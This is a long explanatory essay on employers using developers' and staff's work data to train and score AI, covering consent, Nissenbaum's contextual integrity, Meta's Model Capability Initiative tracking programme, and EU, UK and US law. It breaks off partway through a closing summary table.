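Few workplace AI tools offer a good alternative to developers who refuse to use them. A developer who refuses may work more slowly than colleagues who accept, and her employer may also be able to see that she refused. Copilot Memory, for example, records each opt-out in the company's audit log. There may be a sound administrative reason for this, but it gives employees who worry about seeming uncooperative another reason not to opt out.

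The board's position that consent at work almost never counts may seem paternalistic, since developers are adults, many are well paid, and some would happily let a model learn from their reviews. The film crew example suggests making refusal low-risk enough that agreement means something. A company could ask for volunteers through a third party and tell managers only how many people had agreed. This would work for a study of typing habits, but much less well for pull requests, because each one involves several people.

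Withdrawn consent is technically difficult to honor once a model has been fine-tuned on a developer's comments. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, but the company must stop any further use that relied on that consent. It can fairly easily delete an index entry or a saved preference, but with a fine-tuned model it might only be able to keep the comments out of the next version.

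### One refusal in a shared history

If a developer refuses to let a model learn from her work, her name is still in the Git history and her colleagues' comments still describe her mistakes. If the company removed only what she wrote, a colleague's comment that she had repeated a rounding error from March would stay in the training data without her reply.

The company could instead leave out every discussion she took part in, but that would also remove other people's work. In a team of eight where each pull request involves three people and every combination is equally common, one refusal would remove about 38% of the discussions, two would remove 64%, and three would remove 82%. A small minority could therefore nearly veto the whole project, and colleagues who know that may pressure them to agree. But if the company ignores refusals, the majority decides for everyone.

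Most old records also include people whom nobody asked for consent. A programmer who left in 2019 wrote her comments for a few teammates, years before anyone thought of training an assistant on them, and the company may not have her current address. Outside contributors to an open-source project chose to publish their code, and an open-source licence may let a company reuse it, but the licence does not address whether the company may score their temperament from a thread about a bug. The records can also include clients who reported faults by email and never joined the project.

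A person who agrees to share their work can also hand over other people's data. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs as training material, with instructions to remove confidential information first. The contractors' own consent did not cover the former colleagues who had helped write those files.

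Individual consent is probably not enough for shared records, nor always possible to get. A team needs some other way to decide which uses are acceptable.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than secrecy or complete control over information. For example, a doctor who shares a patient's information with a specialist respects the norms of medicine, but sharing it with the patient's employer would violate them, even if the patient never asked for secrecy.

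To describe a flow, Nissenbaum identifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle. If a new practice changes any of these, it may violate the norms. Here is what happens to Jonas's comment on Ana's rounding error in three cases:

| | Teaching a new colleague | Training a model | Dismissing Ana |
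|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A teammate | The company | Someone with access to the records |
| Recipient | A programmer on the same team | The vendor or the company's own AI staff, then users of the model | Ana's manager and the personnel department |
| About | Ana, though the lesson doesn't need her name | Ana and Jonas, among many others | Ana |
| Information | An error and how to avoid it | Thousands of comments and changes | A history of Ana's errors |
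| Terms | Help with shared work | An agreement that the team may never have seen | Evidence against an employee |

Teaching fits the norms of code review best. Teams write comments partly so that others can learn from them, and a new colleague who reads Jonas's explanation is using it much as he intended. Naming Ana on a slide in a company-wide talk on common mistakes would be different, because the audience would be much larger and her name would add nothing to the lesson.

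For training, the answer depends largely on who will use the model. A model used only by Ana's team does something close to teaching. A vendor's general model could pass the team's habits on to strangers, which Ana and Jonas had no reason to expect when they wrote their comments. Few teams have had time to settle on norms for either use, so the theory's answer is less certain here.

Using review comments to dismiss someone changes both who receives them and the terms on which they were shared. Nissenbaum would also ask how this new flow of information affects the purpose of code review, which is to catch errors. Reviewers need to be frank to do that. If Jonas knew that his comments could cost Ana her job, he might phone her instead or let a small fault pass. The company would then have a less useful record and perhaps worse software. This doesn't rule out every disciplinary use. If a developer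 deliberately hid a back door in the code, few colleagues would think it improper for the company to use the commit as evidence, since teams keep authorship records partly to hold people accountable.

One objection to Nissenbaum's theory is that it favours existing habits. Automated tests of every pull request were once new, and they also record people's failures. Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information can be better than the old one, and would compare them by the interests they affect, the moral and political values at stake and the purposes of the setting. This reply is reasonable, but it makes existing norms only a starting point, and people still have to argue about values.

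It can also be hard to say which setting applies, because a pull request is both a conversation between colleagues and a piece of paid work. An employer could argue that managers have always read code before promoting someone, so assessment is already one of the norms. The developers could answer that a manager reading a few pull requests and asking about them differs from software scoring them all. Both descriptions are fair, and the theory doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

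A more troubling objection is that employers can change the norms by ignoring them. If every large company scored commits for ten years, new programmers would expect it, and it would no longer break any norm. Staff would then have to object that the practice harmed them, whether or not it was normal. Kornweitz prefers this test of harm for any new use of data.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

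In 2026 Meta began recording its staff to train AI, and the dispute that followed raised nearly all of these questions. The programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), covered US employees generally, not only programmers. The signatories of the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* include a marketing manager, a product designer and one of Meta's lawyers.

Meta announced the programme to staff in April. Reuters reported that the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally took screenshots. According to an internal memo, Meta's models still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta's spokesman Andy Stone promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. He added that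 safeguards protected "sensitive content", but didn't say what that included.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave employees answers close to the first premise of the employer's argument. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes his reply to someone who asked about opting out: "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". The software could record Gmail, so he suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email on their work computers. When asked about a privacy review, he said the project had completed "the usual kind". Meta did not install the software in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and stronger protection for workers.

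The programme was larger than staff had first heard. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. An internal question-and-answer document confirmed that the software would capture US employees' chats and emails with colleagues abroad. A European employee's messages could therefore be collected even if the software was not on her computer. Meta said it had notified staff outside the US of this, but their only way to refuse was to avoid writing to US colleagues.

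According to the same document, Meta would separate the data from details identifying employees, so it could not look up or delete one person's records. This may reduce the risk that a manager finds Ana's keystrokes, but it also means she can't withdraw them. And text on a screen can still identify her after the company has removed her employee number. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, objected that employees had written their chats to do their jobs, and that feeding those chats into a model was incompatible with that purpose. Her argument is about European law, but it closely resembles Nissenbaum's.

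Meta told its main European privacy regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission, that neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". This doesn't answer the complaint that Meta was collecting this information, because a company can collect data without that being its main aim.

One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's log files, and others repeated the analysis. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which gave it access to code changes, visited web addresses, copied text and records of when computers went to sleep and woke up, and that it stored this data unencrypted. If she was right, Meta was using software it had justified on security grounds to collect data for another purpose. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims, and her post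 later disappeared.

Meta's ownership of the laptops didn't settle every question about consent, because the software also used the internet connections of employees working from home. Some found that its uploads used up their monthly internet allowance within days.

#### The protest and the pause button

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta employees put up flyers against the programme in at least five US offices on 12 May. The flyers asked whether people wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". They appeared about a week before Meta's layoffs were due to begin, so signing the petition then was risky. By mid-June, more than 1,600 people had signed. That was a small share of Meta's staff, but the rest were not necessarily willing.

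In leaked audio of a company meeting, Mark Zuckerberg defended the project. He said that models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. His defence implies that Meta could have paid people who had agreed to be recorded, but thought its own employees would make better examples.

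Meta made a small concession on 2 June. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) reports that a memo by Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI unit, let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Those who could apply included remote workers with bandwidth or charging problems and staff who handle sensitive material, according to the news site DIGIT. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that the memo gave no criteria for approving requests.

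Meta's pause button was useful to an employee about to book a medical appointment, but it fell far short of consent because recording remained the default and employees had to anticipate each sensitive moment. Exemptions required Meta's approval, so the company could overrule an employee's refusal to be recorded.

#### The exposure and suspension

Meta then failed to restrict who inside the company could read the data. Kasriel later said Meta had discovered the problem on 18 June and addressed it within four hours, but the first fix failed, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. On Monday 22 June, an internal security notice warned that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone at Meta. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* lists private conversations, full prompts, and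 "people and performance data" among the contents. One employee also reported seeing tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5.

Bosworth told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Meta suspended it that day, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

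The exposure also weakened the promise about performance reviews. While the tables were open, managers could apparently have read the data too, and only their own restraint would have stopped them from using it in appraisals. There is no evidence that any of them used it. The employees suing Meta over its layoffs allege that the company used keystroke and activity data to choose whom to lay off, which would break the promise if the data came from MCI. Meta rejects their claims.

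The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. It had not said how it had used the data it already held, or whether it had trained models on them. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures.

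#### Consent, security and replacement

Employees had several different objections to MCI, and a change that answered one could leave the others untouched.

| Concern | What employees objected to | What Meta did or said |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | They could not refuse, although the petition claims that some executives could | Added pauses and exemptions, then indicated that a revived programme would be optional |
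| Security | The software could capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and the data might leak | Cited its safeguards and privacy review, then suspended the programme after the exposure |
| Replacement by AI | They were helping to build software that might take their jobs | Described a future in which agents do most of the work and people direct and review them |

The security objection has the strongest evidence. The petition warned in May of "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", and within weeks the data was open to the whole company. Meta could in principle fix this with stricter access controls, and some employees might then drop their opposition. Others would still object even if the data were perfectly secure, including the engineer who wrote that having her screen recorded without her consent amounted to exploitation.

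Making the programme optional would address much of the objection about consent. Meta would still have to show that refusing did not affect anyone's career, which would be hard to believe during layoffs at a company that was urging staff to use AI. It would also need a way to exclude messages from people who had not volunteered. The existing design could not delete an individual's records, so an employee who changed her mind could stop future recording but could not have the data already collected deleted.

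Consent does least to address developers' fear of being replaced. If a few thousand volunteers provided enough recordings to train an agent, it could do the work of colleagues who had refused just as well as the volunteers' own. Each volunteer might choose freely and be well informed, perhaps in return for a bonus, but the others would still bear some of the harm. Some of Meta's British staff, whose computers did not have the recording software, have turned to a union. Eleanor Payne, an organiser with United Tech and Allied Workers, told Reuters that staff were being "forced to train the inefficient systems being positioned to replace them". A union can bargain over what happens to people's jobs once those systems work, including the jobs of employees who were never recorded.

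## What does the law require of employers and vendors?

Developers can rarely refuse their employer freely, so a European company that analyses their work usually needs a legal ground other than consent. In the United States, by contrast, an employer may monitor its own systems unless a particular rule forbids it. California has gone furthest in restricting such monitoring, most recently with laws its governor signed on 30 September 2026. Some of the most important rules in both Europe and California don't apply until 2027.

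### Legitimate interests

The GDPR lists six grounds for using personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or someone else. An employer can rely on the contract to process Ana's bank details, because it can't pay her without them. But it can employ her without a reliability score, so most analysis of repositories has to rest on legitimate interests.

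The EU's Court of Justice applies a three-step test, and a company must pass every step:

1. The company must have a legitimate interest. This is usually easy. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that passed its members' details to sponsors for money, the court accepted that even a purely commercial interest can count if it is lawful.
2. The company must need the data for that interest. It fails this step if a less intrusive method would work just as well.
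3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Their reasonable expectations matter here, and so do the likely consequences for them.

The steps give quite different results for two uses of the same repository:

| Step | An index that answers questions about code | A ranking of named developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Programmers find and repair code faster | Managers assess staff and set pay |
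| Need | The search needs the files, but not authors' names or private chat | Managers could read some of each person's work and discuss it with them |
| Balance | Colleagues can already open the files and expect others to read them | A wrong score could cost someone a promotion, and few developers expected their commits to produce one |
| Likely result | Passes, if the company leaves out what the search doesn't need | Probably fails |

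The ranking is hardest to justify at the second step, where an employer would have to show that it needs the ranking to assess staff. That is difficult when the available numbers measure a developer's work so poorly. The employer would have a better case for letting a manager look through one developer's pull requests before an appraisal.

The index could also be unlawful if the company added the team's chat to it. Ana's remark that her son is ill is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, along with data on religion and trade union membership. A legitimate interest isn't enough for these kinds of data, and the company must also meet one of a short list of special conditions. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also cover information that reveals such facts only indirectly. A company that used a weekly gap in someone's commits to work out that she keeps the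 Sabbath would therefore find that very hard to justify.

When a company relies on legitimate interests to use personal data, people can object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A developer whose former partner works at the same company might object to a dashboard that shows when she is working.

The EU may soon add an article to the GDPR that would expressly allow companies to use personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest when they develop or run an AI system, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many vendors already rely on this ground, though its use for training has been disputed. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The current rules still apply, as the European Parliament does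 not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

### New uses for old records

Under the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specific purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, is the law's main protection against function creep. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the company must consider how closely it is linked to the original one, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards are in place.

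Most of these points weigh against ranking developers. Developers wrote their commits and comments to work together, and a ranking could affect their pay. An employer that still wants to rank them must find a separate justification and tell staff about the new purpose before it starts.

The GDPR has looser rules for statistics, provided the company protects the data and doesn't use the results to make decisions about individuals. A monthly count of faults across a whole company could qualify, but a table with a row for each developer wouldn't if managers used it for appraisals.

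Even a trial of new software can break these rules. A German company tested Workday, a cloud service for managing personnel, with real employee data that it sent to its parent company. An agreement with its works council, which represents employees, allowed it to transfer certain details. But the company also sent others, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers, and an employee sued.

The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that an agreement between an employer and staff representatives can't lower the GDPR's standards. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who brought the case €200 for losing control of his data. The same award to 5,000 employees would total €1 million.

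A vendor's duties depend on who decides what happens to the data. If the vendor handles a team's code only on the customer's instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR. It must have a written contract that limits what it does, keep the data secure, and help the customer answer requests from staff. If the vendor trains its own models on the data for its own benefit, it becomes a controller. It then needs its own legal ground, and the employer needs one for handing the data over.

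Data protection law can still apply to personal data after a model has been trained on it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. The board left regulators to decide this case by case. A vendor whose model can complete a developer's name and email address would struggle to meet that standard.

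### Impact assessments and access requests

The GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the planned use, explains why the company needs it, and sets out the risks and what the company will do about them. If the risk remains high even with safeguards, the company must consult the regulator before it starts.

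European regulators list nine warning signs in their guidance and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring and the involvement of vulnerable people. Employees count as vulnerable because they have much less power than their employer. One of the regulators' examples is a company that monitors its employees' workstations and internet use.

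A tool that ranked developers would therefore need an assessment. A simple code index might not need one, but a short assessment would be an easy way to find out whether the tool also collects chat. The employer is responsible for the assessment, even when the vendor understands the software far better.

A developer can also ask her employer for a copy of her personal data. The employer must normally answer within a month and explain why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it will keep it. The right covers what others have written about her. In 2017 an Irish trainee accountant wanted to see his exam paper, and the Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were personal data about him. Jonas's comments on Ana's rounding error are probably her data for the same reason. They are also partly Jonas's data, so the employer may have to remove some details before it hands over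 a private discussion between reviewers.

A case from Finland shows one limit of the right. A bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked at his customer records, and he asked for their names. The Court of Justice decided in 2023 that he could find out when and why they had looked, but not normally who they were. A developer could use this right to learn that someone had opened her usage report three days before a round of layoffs.

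### Scores and automated decisions

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as dismissal clearly does. Many companies assumed they could avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision, but the Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023.

The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it's possible that nobody would have to answer for the score, because the lender often doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it.

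The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning applies easily to a vendor that scores developers. If an employer dismissed everyone with a reliability score below 40, the vendor's calculation would probably count as the decision. If a manager looked at the score along with a developer's work, her colleagues' views and her own explanation, the calculation probably wouldn't count as the decision. Much would depend on how often managers went against the score.

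Courts also look at what the human reviewer actually did. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for possible fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic.

Automated decisions are lawful only when a contract with the person requires them, a law allows them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case.

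People can also ask how the system reached its result. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. One way to explain a score is to show how different data would have changed it. Ana's employer might have to tell her, for instance, that her score would have been acceptable if she had answered reviews a day sooner. If the vendor objects that this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the vendor's interest against Ana's.

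### Three cases of monitored computers

The best-known European judgment on monitoring is *Bărbulescu v Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer who worked in sales, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers, and in July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, the company showed him a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him.

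In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect the private life of an employee whose company had read his messages. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him beforehand that it might read them, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The court did not forbid monitoring, but it told national courts to check whether the employee was warned, how extensive the monitoring was, the employer's reasons, the alternatives and the consequences for the employee. A handbook clause banning private use of company systems is therefore not enough to justify reading what employees write.

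In the same year, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the case of a programmer whose employer had announced that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems. The employer then installed a keylogger, which recorded everything he typed and took regular screenshots. It dismissed him after the records showed that he had worked on a computer game and on jobs for his father's company. He admitted some of this but said he had mostly done it during breaks. The court refused to consider the records because the employer had had no concrete suspicion against him when it installed the keylogger, and he kept his job.

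The French regulator, the CNIL, fined an estate agency €40,000 in December 2024. The company's software treated employees as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes, depending on the setting. The company could cut their pay for inactive periods they didn't explain or make up. The software also took regular screenshots, and cameras filmed the office continuously with sound. The CNIL objected that the software didn't measure working time properly, because people are often working when they aren't typing, for example in meetings or on the phone. The company had also failed to write an impact assessment or to inform staff adequately.

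The CNIL considered the company's small size when it set the fine. Such software would also record a developer who reads documentation for 20 minutes as inactive.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. It adds to the GDPR, which still applies, as the amending regulation of July 2026 confirms (EUR-Lex).

Since 2 February 2025, companies may not sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, this includes software that infers emotions from the way someone types, but not software that judges the tone of a written text. The ban therefore wouldn't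 stop a company from running sentiment analysis on Ana's review comments, though the company would still need a legal ground under the GDPR.

The Act also has a class of high-risk systems, which are legal but come with many duties. This class includes AI that companies use to monitor or evaluate workers, decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour. Lawmakers included these systems because they can noticeably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

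The European Commission's *Employment*, a page from its help desk for the Act, gives examples from draft guidelines on high-risk systems (May 2026). The Commission classes as high-risk a law firm's system that scores lawyers on their billing hours, how long they take over assignments and how quickly they answer emails, then uses the score to decide who gets which clients. This example closely resembles a developer score. The Commission excludes from the high-risk class a courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge to mistakes, because any monitoring of staff is incidental. It also excludes a system that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training.

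By the same reasoning, a model that scores Ana would be high-risk, but a tool that finds slow tests in a repository would not. A coaching tool that showed only Ana how to improve might not be high-risk either, though this would be less clear if the tool analysed her daily work, because the Commission's example covers only training.

The Act exempts some systems that carry out only narrow tasks, such as sorting documents. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that this exemption isn't available for profiling, so it won't help a vendor whose product scores people. But the Act covers only AI, so a spreadsheet that adds up each developer's merged pull requests would probably fall outside it, even though it can do the same damage.

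#### Duties from December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems at work were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Providers have most of the duties. They must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. An employer that deploys the system must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it.

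An employer can become a provider without writing any software. Suppose a vendor sells a usage dashboard for planning costs, and a customer uses it to evaluate programmers. The customer has changed the dashboard's purpose and, if the dashboard is an AI system, may take on the provider's duties. The original vendor must normally help by providing information and technical access, but the amended text exempts vendors that clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to warn customers against using their reports to judge individuals.

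According to Cooley, systems already on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new duties until their design changes significantly. This could keep an old scoring product exempt for some time, but online software changes so often that many vendors will probably lose the exemption.

Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied the Act's rules on work, argues that the Act relies too heavily on product safety law and doesn't deal with the unequal power of employers and workers. The duty to inform staff supports her point, because an employer has to tell developers that it will score them, but the Act gives them no right to refuse. German law gives developers' representatives much more influence.

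### German works councils

Employees in Germany can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer can't introduce technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" until the council agrees. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

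Germany's labour courts have long interpreted "designed" to mean only that a device is capable of monitoring people, whether or not the employer intends to use it that way. A coding assistant that records each user's activity therefore falls under section 87 even if the employer bought it only to write code and never opens the reports. Individual developers can't waive the council's right by clicking "accept".

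An employer's legal obligations can depend on whose account a developer uses. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered a company that let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts. The works council asked the court to block this, but the court refused because, although ChatGPT's maker might record what employees did, the employer couldn't see those records. An employer that provides Copilot accounts and can download a report on each user is in a different position, because it can see such records.

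The Hamburg ruling has awkward consequences for privacy because private accounts keep the employer from seeing what developers ask but often give the vendor more freedom to train on the company's code. A company that moves its staff to business accounts to protect the code will usually have to negotiate with the works council first.

In practice, the employer and the works council usually write a works agreement. For a coding assistant, it could list the permitted features, limit usage reports to groups, name the few administrators who may see individual records, and bar the use of those records in appraisals. It also needs a rule for updates. GitHub added several kinds of per-user data to Copilot's reports within a year, so an agreement covering only the original fields would soon have been out of date. A change that lets the employer see more can require the council's agreement again.

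The employer must tell the council about planned AI systems in good time, and the council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. These rights don't help developers at workplaces that haven't elected a council, which are common among small software companies. A council also cannot approve something the GDPR forbids, as the Workday case showed.

### The United Kingdom

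British law still closely resembles the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance tells employers to choose a legal ground, explain the monitoring to staff and use the least intrusive method that works. Employers must write an impact assessment before they record keystrokes, or if the monitoring could cost workers money, for example through performance management. The regulator also notes that people expect more privacy at home than in an office, which matters for remote developers. It allows secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime.

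In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record more than 2,000 employees' attendance. The company hadn't shown that it needed the scans when it could have used cards, and it hadn't offered staff a clear alternative. An employer that uses screenshots to check developers' working hours would also have to show that it needs them.

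Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make serious decisions about people entirely by machine on most legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. Companies must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and have a human review it if asked. A British employer could therefore let software choose whom to discipline in some cases where an EU employer could not. Employment law still applies, and a tribunal may find a dismissal unfair if nobody properly investigated.

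### Federal law in the United States

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the main federal law on monitoring communications, forbids people to intercept messages or break into stored ones, but its exceptions cover most monitoring by employers. An employer can intercept messages if one party has consented, and companies usually get that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. An employer can also read messages stored on systems it provides. The law therefore gives little protection to repositories, tickets and assistant logs on company accounts.

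Personal accounts have more legal protection than work accounts. In a 2008 case in New York, a fitness company read a former employee's private email after finding his password saved on a work computer. The court held that this broke federal law, even though the company owned the computer.

Other federal laws limit what employers do with the information. Employers may not use it to discriminate or to punish people for taking protected leave, which is the basis of the suit over Meta's layoffs. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who discuss pay and conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. A company that searched its chat for people who might organise a union could break that law. In 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel issued a memo proposing a stricter approach to electronic surveillance, but her successor withdrew it in February 2025.

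Vendors face few specific duties under US federal law. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a vendor that trained on code after promising not to would risk legal action.

Several states already had rules on electronic monitoring, but many of them require little more than a notice. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center exaggerated only slightly when she told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that "there are literally no rules of the road" for it.

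### State notice laws

New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they may monitor email, phone or internet use. Staff must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where staff can see it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and may not use it in a way that discriminates. Colorado, Connecticut and Texas also have laws on AI at work, but all are narrower than California's, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026).

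### California

California's privacy act has covered employees fully since January 2023. It applies to businesses above certain thresholds, including those with annual revenue of more than about $26 million. A developer at such a company can ask what personal information it holds about her, correct mistakes and ask it to delete some of the data. She can also limit how it uses sensitive information, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The company can refuse to delete records it needs, so a developer couldn't use the act to have her personal information removed from the Git history.

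The state's privacy agency has added rules on automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software to replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal must notify people beforehand and explain the result on request. It must also let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person. An employer can avoid these duties if a manager who understands the output also considers other evidence and has the power to reach a different result.

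Businesses must also write a risk assessment if they use automated processing to infer how well employees perform from systematic observation of them. This applies even if a manager makes every decision. Companies that were already doing this before 2026 have until the end of 2027 to write the assessment, but those that start later must write it before they start.

#### The laws of September 2026

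California's new law SB 947, whose main rules concern automated discipline and dismissal, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he did so partly because he thought it would require companies to give notice when they used "even the most innocuous tools".

The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for such decisions. It also forbids them to use such a system, for any decision, to break labour or civil rights laws or to infer protected traits such as an employee's religion or disability. The definition of an automated system includes ordinary statistics as well as AI, so it could cover scores that fall outside the EU's AI Act. But it excludes databases and calculators, so it is unclear whether it covers a simple table of commits.

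If an employer relies primarily on a system's output, it must follow these steps:

1. A person checks the output against the data behind it or other evidence, such as the employee's work or reviews by colleagues.
2. If the person can't confirm the output, or finds it wrong, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
3. The employer tells the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person confirmed the result.
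4. On request, the employer describes the employee's own data that the system used.

In the first step, a reviewer may confirm a score by looking only at the data that produced it. If Ana's score was low because she spent the month mentoring, the reviewer would see from her commits that she had written little code, but might never learn why. The second step would help her only if the reviewer realised that the score was incomplete.

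The legislature also removed some employee rights from the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) records earlier versions that would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their data from the last 12 months. The final law instead gives them a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is very little for a large software company, although courts can also award damages and legal fees.

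SB 947 makes it easier for employees to prove their case. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The law comes too late for the employees who sued Meta over its layoffs, who struggled because they had no evidence of how the company had chosen them.

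A second law, California's AB 1883, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or to collect data from their nervous systems. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), "surveillance tool" includes any system that collects employees' communications. Unlike the EU's ban, California's isn't limited to biometric data, so it probably covers software that searches a team's chat for signs of frustration. The law doesn't specify an effective date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws.

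An earlier version of AB 1883 would also have stopped employers from inferring whether workers were engaged in protected activity, such as organising a union, but the final text left that out. SB 947 forbids employers to predict that someone will exercise their legal rights and then act against them, but only if the employer uses an automated decision system to do it.

California doesn't require employers to tell staff about every use of AI at work. A bill that would have required this died in committee in 2026, and Tech Times UK reports that the state's union federation plans to try again.

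### Who must do what

| Jurisdiction | Employer | Vendor | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Find a legal ground for each purpose, inform staff, assess high risks, answer access requests, avoid dismissals by machine alone | Follow the customer's instructions, or find its own legal ground for training | In force; reform under negotiation |
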